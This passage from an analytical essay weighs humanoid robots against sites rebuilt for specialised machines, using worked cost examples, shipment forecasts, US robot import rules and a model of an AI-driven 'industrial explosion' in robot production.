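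If such a site stops, other sites usually take over its work. If ten equal sites share the work, each needs about 11% spare capacity so that any nine can do the work of all ten. At the example's construction cost, this spare capacity costs up to $2.2 million per site, or about $226,000 a year. It protects against a fire at one site, but not against a software fault that stops all ten, which could happen if they all run the same software.

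Stops, entry routes, manual controls and spare capacity would add about $365,000, or 7%, to the rebuilt site's annual cost. If the old site needed only independent stops and rehearsals, humanoids would become the cheaper choice there at about 65% of human speed, down from 71%.

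## How the choice affects the speed of automation

Rebuilding could automate more work than humanoids for several years, because makers still sell very few humanoids and a new site designed for machines can replace a lot of labour at once. Humanoids do seem quicker to adopt, since a firm that rebuilds has to wait for designers, officials, builders and the power company.

### The slowest step on each route

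Humanoids can spread only as fast as the tightest limit on their use allows. Suppose makers can assemble 750,000 humanoids a year, suppliers can provide hands and motors for 500,000, technicians can set up 300,000, and customers have only 200,000 new jobs that the software can do reliably. Only 200,000 humanoids a year would start work, and a new assembly plant wouldn't raise that number. In late 2026 software and reliability seem to be the tightest limits, since most humanoids still go to laboratories, schools and shows. Parts could become the next limit. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* describes the suppliers of many critical parts as still at an early stage for large-scale production.

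At a rebuilt site, most steps follow one another, so their times add up. Suppose design takes 9 months, permits 12, construction 18, and installing and testing the machines 6, for a total of 45 months. If the utility needs 36 months after the design to provide a larger power connection, installation and testing can't be completed until 6 months after the power arrives in month 45, so the site can't open until month 51. Faster construction wouldn't bring the opening forward, because the builders already finish in month 39.

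Across a whole industry, the pace of rebuilding also depends on how quickly owners give up their old sites.

### How long factories and warehouses last

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis assumes that warehouses last 40 years and industrial buildings 31 when it estimates depreciation. If owners replaced buildings only when they wore out, they would replace 2.5% of warehouses and 3.2% of industrial buildings each year.

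Actual buildings seem to last longer than 40 years. The US Energy Information Administration's 2012 survey of commercial buildings, which includes warehouses but not factories, found that about half dated from before 1980, so the median age was about 32 years. If owners demolished every building at 40 and the total stayed the same, the median would be 20. A median of 32 suggests a life of about 64 years, or a replacement rate of 1.6% a year. In New York City, where redevelopment is especially difficult, Rollet's figures for all types of property give a rate of only about 0.14% a year.

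However, these rates describe whole buildings, and an owner can replace the racking or machinery inside much sooner. The share of North Carolina cotton mills using electricity rose by nearly 4 percentage points a year, partly because existing mills could convert. Such a retrofit is quicker than waiting to replace the building, but it may bring less of the benefit.

### Fast growth from a small base

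IDC counted about 18,500 humanoid shipments in 2025 and expects more than 750,000 in 2030, according to Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*. The implied yearly growth rate is

g = (750,000 / 18,500)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 1.10, or 110%

A replacement rate of 2.5% is far lower than 110%, but 2.5% of a very large number of sites can involve more labour than a few hundred thousand robots can supply.

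Converting robots into hours of work makes the two easier to compare. Suppose each humanoid runs 12 hours a day, 300 days a year, at 70% of human speed. It would do 2,520 hours of human work a year, as much as 1.26 people working 2,000 hours each. If humanoids last three years, about 1.28 million would exist at the end of 2030. If 70% of those do real work, they would supply about 2.3 billion hours a year, equal to 1.1 million workers.

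Now suppose all of them work in an invented sector with 100 million workers, spread evenly over its sites. Owners replace 2.5% of the sites each year, and a site designed for machines needs 60% less labour. The table compares designing a fifth of the replacement sites for machines with designing all of them that way. Figures are in millions of workers' worth of labour, and the rebuilding columns cover sites opened since the start of 2026.

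| End of year | Humanoids | Rebuilding, one new site in five | Rebuilding, every new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 2028 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 2030 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 2031 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| 2033 | 10 | 2.4 | 12 |
| 2034 | 22 | 2.7 | 13.5 |

Humanoids overtake rebuilding in 2031 in the first case and in 2034 in the second. The later rows extend growth at 110% past the end of IDC's forecast, which would mean sales of about 14.5 million humanoids in 2034. These rows illustrate compounding and are not a prediction.

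While sales grow by 110% a year, misjudging how useful each robot is has a limited effect on the timing. If each humanoid did half as much work, humanoids would reach the same total amount of work about 11 months later. IDC says about 30% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went into real-world work, while Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). That gap equals about 14 months of growth. Misjudging the growth rate matters much more. If sales grew by 55% a year instead of 110%, makers would sell only about 166,000 humanoids in 2030.

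### How good the forecasts have been

In April 2026, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast shipments of more than 510,000 humanoid robots in 2030. By October, IDC had raised its forecast by nearly half, to more than 750,000. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of about 60,000 in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030. If it is right about 2026, shipments would have to grow by 88% a year from then to reach IDC's October figure. Both firms sell research to technology companies, which tend to welcome forecasts of a growing market.

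Forecasts for 2026 have been too low. The investment bank Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for Chinese humanoid shipments from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*. I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* gave a forecast that Chinese output would nearly double. Counterpoint's figures for the first nine months already total about 38,000 robots worldwide, more than twice its 2025 total.

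Long-range forecasts of the market's value are even less certain. According to BSIC, a student investment club, Barclays estimates $35 billion in 2035 in its base case and $200 billion in its high case, while Morgan Stanley estimates $5 trillion in 2050. At $30,000 per robot, Barclays' figures would mean sales of about 1.2 million and 6.7 million robots a year. Banks can earn fees when robot makers raise money, so they too have a reason to be optimistic, though both banks' estimates could still turn out too low.

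Tesla's plans are the most ambitious. Sellers reports that Tesla began making Optimus on a production line in California in late 2026, and that Elon Musk said it would need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week. That is about a million a year, more than IDC expects from the whole world in 2030. In January 2025 Musk expected Tesla to build several thousand that year and was confident that they would do useful work, but Tesla shipped a few hundred at most, and its own factories made no material use of them. He now expects to begin selling Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027.

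Gartner (2026), which advises companies that buy technology, is much more cautious. It predicts that through 2028 fewer than 100 companies will take humanoids beyond experiments in manufacturing and supply chains, and fewer than 20 will use them in production. Even a trial can be expensive. Agility charges employers about $500,000 to test Digit in their own operations, according to Sellers.

Gartner and IDC could both be right. IDC's growth rate implies about 170,000 shipments in 2028, but shops, parks and laboratories could buy most of them, and a single large manufacturer could use thousands. So far, analysts have underestimated humanoid shipments and Tesla has overestimated what its robots would do, and Tesla's mistake matters more for the speed of automation.

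### How fast production could rise

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* points out that software can spread almost instantly, but factories have to build every robot. A sudden advance in AI could therefore create demand for robots years before factories could meet it.

Converting existing car factories to make robots could speed up automation. The writer Benjamin Todd estimates the possible output in *How quickly could robots scale up?* The world produces about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each is 135 billion kg of machinery. If half of this capacity could produce 80 kg robots instead, factories would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks the conversion might take less than five years, but asks for evidence from people who know manufacturing and notes that a single part, such as a sensor, could delay production. Weight is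 a crude measure of capacity, because a robot hand needs far more precision gears per kilogram than a car body.

In a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that wartime aircraft production grew about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. Using this as a guide, he would expect humanoid production to grow about tenfold a year if countries treated the robots as the key to winning a war. At that rate, production would rise from 60,000 a year to a billion a year in just over four years, compared with about 13 years at 110% annual growth. As a peacetime comparison, a participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* points to the robotaxi company Waymo, which has working technology but still needs years to build vehicles and win regulators' approval.

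Making more humanoids should also make them cheaper. Todd assumes that costs fall by about 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar panels. IDC's forecast implies 5.3 doublings, which would cut the cost of a $30,000 robot to about $9,000. At that cost, the humanoid's break-even speed in the earlier worked example would fall from 71% to 44% of human speed, and more owners would keep their old buildings.

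### Chinese supply and American restrictions

Chinese companies made about 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, by IDC's count, and they also supply many of the parts for American humanoids. So a trade dispute or a shortage of one type of motor could slow production in several countries at once.

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose approval most electronic devices need before they go on sale, stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots. *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (FCC, 2026) cites government concerns about dependence on foreign suppliers and about outsiders spying through the robots or controlling them. Shops can still import and sell models the FCC has already approved, according to an FCC fact sheet.

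According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, the rule covers networked robots over 4.4 pounds (2 kg) that move along the ground, so it probably applies to many warehouse vehicles as well as humanoids. Arms bolted to a factory floor are exempt. A robot counts as domestic if it is made in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost (75% from 2029), though the parts test doesn't apply to ordinary off-the-shelf products. Foreign makers can apply for an exception until January 2028, but those that depend heavily on Chinese suppliers are unlikely to get one. Intel got an exemption for foreign-made factory robots in October, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

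IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) estimates that, if the ban stays, American humanoid sales will be 41% below IDC's normal forecast in 2027 and 58% below it in 2030. If the market would otherwise double each year, a 58% shortfall is a delay of about 15 months. IDC doesn't expect American makers to reach large-scale production until the end of 2028, about a year later than Musk's schedule implies. In *FCC Robotics Ban* (2026), IDC adds that "made in America" usually means assembled there from foreign parts, and expects this to continue.

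The effect on the world total should be much smaller, because Chinese customers account for more than 85% of demand, according to Smart Analytics Global figures reported by TechRepublic. IDC expects makers to send more robots to Europe instead.

Trade policy also raises the cost of rebuilding. The White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* describes a temporarily reduced duty of 15% on certain fixed industrial machinery, and International Trade Insights (2026) reports that steel racks became subject to metal tariffs in June. If $10 million of the example's $20 million rebuild were imported machinery, a 15% duty would add $1.5 million. Humanoids would then become the cheaper choice at 68% of human speed instead of 71%. The FCC notice that restricts robots also restricts new foreign power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries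 to a site's power supply.

### The industrial explosion

These forecasts assume that people continue to run the factories that make robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, consider what would happen if robots could do that work too. Robots could then build factories that make more robots, which could build more factories, and physical production could grow much faster than it ever has. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to start after AI has automated most mental work and to happen in three stages.

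First, AI directs human workers. It might watch a mechanic through a phone camera and suggest the next step, or coordinate thousands of people on one project. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output could roughly double through better individual work, triple through better-run firms and double again as office workers move to manual jobs, which multiplies to about a tenfold increase after rounding. This stage needs no new robots and can happen in existing buildings, though they acknowledge that it might reduce workers' freedom.

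In the second stage, robots take over the physical work, including making robots. Many machines in many factories can make them together, so no single robot has to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things, since small objects can generally be made faster than large ones.

The most important number for the second stage is how long the robot population takes to double. The last doubling took about six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the first doubling would take under full automation. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of capable AI.

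One way to estimate how fast industry could grow is to compare what factories produce with what their buildings and machines are worth. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that output were new factories and machines, capital would double in about two years. By one estimate, better management by AI could reduce this to a year or less.

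The other method estimates how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's productivity would do work worth six times as much, or $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in about five months. But that price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, which is normally spread over many years of production. Doubling the number of robots within months would require new factories almost immediately, and a factory usually takes one to two years to build. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one to two years, and removing the cost of human mental work brings it back to about one year or less.

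The second method assumes a humanoid far better than any on sale. A humanoid that worked 17 hours a day at 70% of human speed would earn about $60,000 a year and take 20 months to repay $100,000, not counting the cost of new factories.

### Why growth might speed up, and why buildings could slow it

Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper to make with experience, so the robot population could double faster over time. Based on other industries, they think the population would double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If that takes three doublings and the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on. After 18 doublings and just under six years, the population would be doubling in less than a week. They consider doubling times of days or weeks physically possible because fruit flies can double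 in days and rats in about six weeks. The comparison is limited, because flies and rats don't need to build infrastructure such as power stations in order to multiply.

The calculation assumes that every necessary step speeds up, and a building permit may not. A simple model shows the effect. Let a be the number of robots each working robot can make in a year, and let τ be the delay in years before a new robot has somewhere to work. The yearly growth rate r then satisfies

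r = a·e^(−r·τ)

If each working robot builds 0.69 robots a year and new robots can start work immediately, the robot population doubles every 12 months. If each new robot must wait a year for its site to be prepared, doubling takes about 19 months. If better technology raises output to 10 robots a year, the population doubles every 25 days with no delay, but only about every five months with a one-year delay. The better the robots become, the more growth depends on how quickly people or machines can prepare new sites.

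Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. They warn that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and hold back the whole process, and that people may choose to stop at any stage. Their estimate for the first doubling varies from about a year in most of the note to "a few years" at the end of one appendix. These doubts weaken the case for the later, faster doublings more than the general idea that automated production could grow much faster than today's.

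The shape of the robots matters mainly at the start. Humanoids can work in existing factories, so the delay τ is short until those factories are full. They could help an industrial explosion begin without waiting for new buildings. After that, more humanoids need new sites just as other robots do, and a site designed for machines would probably produce more. The first method above doesn't depend on shape, because it compares only output and capital. Davidson and Hadshar also note that people could run the old equipment while factories make new machines for robots, so without humanoids the process would probably start more slowly but could still happen.

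### Humanoids first, specialised robots later?

Davidson and Hadshar expect many of the first robots to be humanoids because most equipment suits human workers. They expect later robots to take more efficient forms. RethinkX similarly expects humanoids to dominate for about a decade. One of its reasons is that people find a human shape familiar and less unsettling to work beside. Later, it expects dog-shaped robots for security and horse-shaped ones for hauling. Once AI is mature and robots are common, specialised designs might make sense again for many jobs.

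Using humanoids first and rebuilding later is plausible for a single old building. The owner can use humanoids for three to six years, or one or two robot lifetimes, learn which tasks robots do well, and rebuild when the savings justify it. Humanoids could also produce the goods and income needed for the rebuilding.

The two-stage view has several problems when applied to the whole economy. It has specialised robots returning in the second stage, but they never left factories and warehouses, where new industrial robots still outnumber humanoids by roughly 80 to one. Gartner expects wheeled robots that can do several jobs to prevail in warehouses while humanoids remain in trials. The timing of the second stage is also uncertain. It could begin before the first has gone very far, because the AI that makes humanoids useful also makes specialised machines easier to install, or it could be delayed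 if cheap humanoids give owners less reason to rebuild.

Making humanoids also requires specialised machines. A plant that makes a million robots a year would be a new site with fixed arms, conveyors and test equipment. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that early autonomous robots might specialise in making other robots. Humanoids and specialised machines would then spread together.

RethinkX supports its forecast of rapid change by pointing out that cars replaced most working horses on the roads in about 15 years. The example is good evidence that a transport system can change quickly, but it counts somewhat against humanoids, because cars weren't shaped like horses and cities rebuilt their streets to suit cars.

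### Which delays AI could shorten

Electrification was slow partly because engineers needed time to work out new layouts and redesign machines. AI could do much of this work in simulation, comparing thousands of layouts and testing how each performs during a breakdown or a busy week. It could also produce construction drawings, check them against building codes, order parts early and direct the builders. Davidson and Hadshar's first stage would therefore help construction as much as manufacturing.

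In the rebuilding example at the start of this section, suppose AI halves the time needed to design and construct the building and to install and test the machines. The site opens after 43.5 months instead of 51, a saving of only 15%, because the power connection still takes three years. If the utility could connect the site in one year, the total would fall to 28.5 months, and permits would be the longest step. An owner could avoid the wait by generating power on site, but would need equipment, fuel or land, and probably another permit.

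Getting a permit is partly paperwork, which AI can speed up for both the applicant and the city. A city might approve a standard warehouse in a day if software could verify that it met every rule. But neighbours also need time to object to lorries or noise, and a council may have good reasons to listen. Concrete still takes time to harden, and a firm that rebuilds on the same plot still loses output during the work.

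AI can also make old sites less attractive by lowering the price of new ones, but it can't end a lease early or make other owners agree to a shared standard. The southern railways spent years with mismatched track before they agreed to change it. Even if AI could quickly design a common bin, lift signal or battery connector, an industry that needs one could face a similar wait for agreement.
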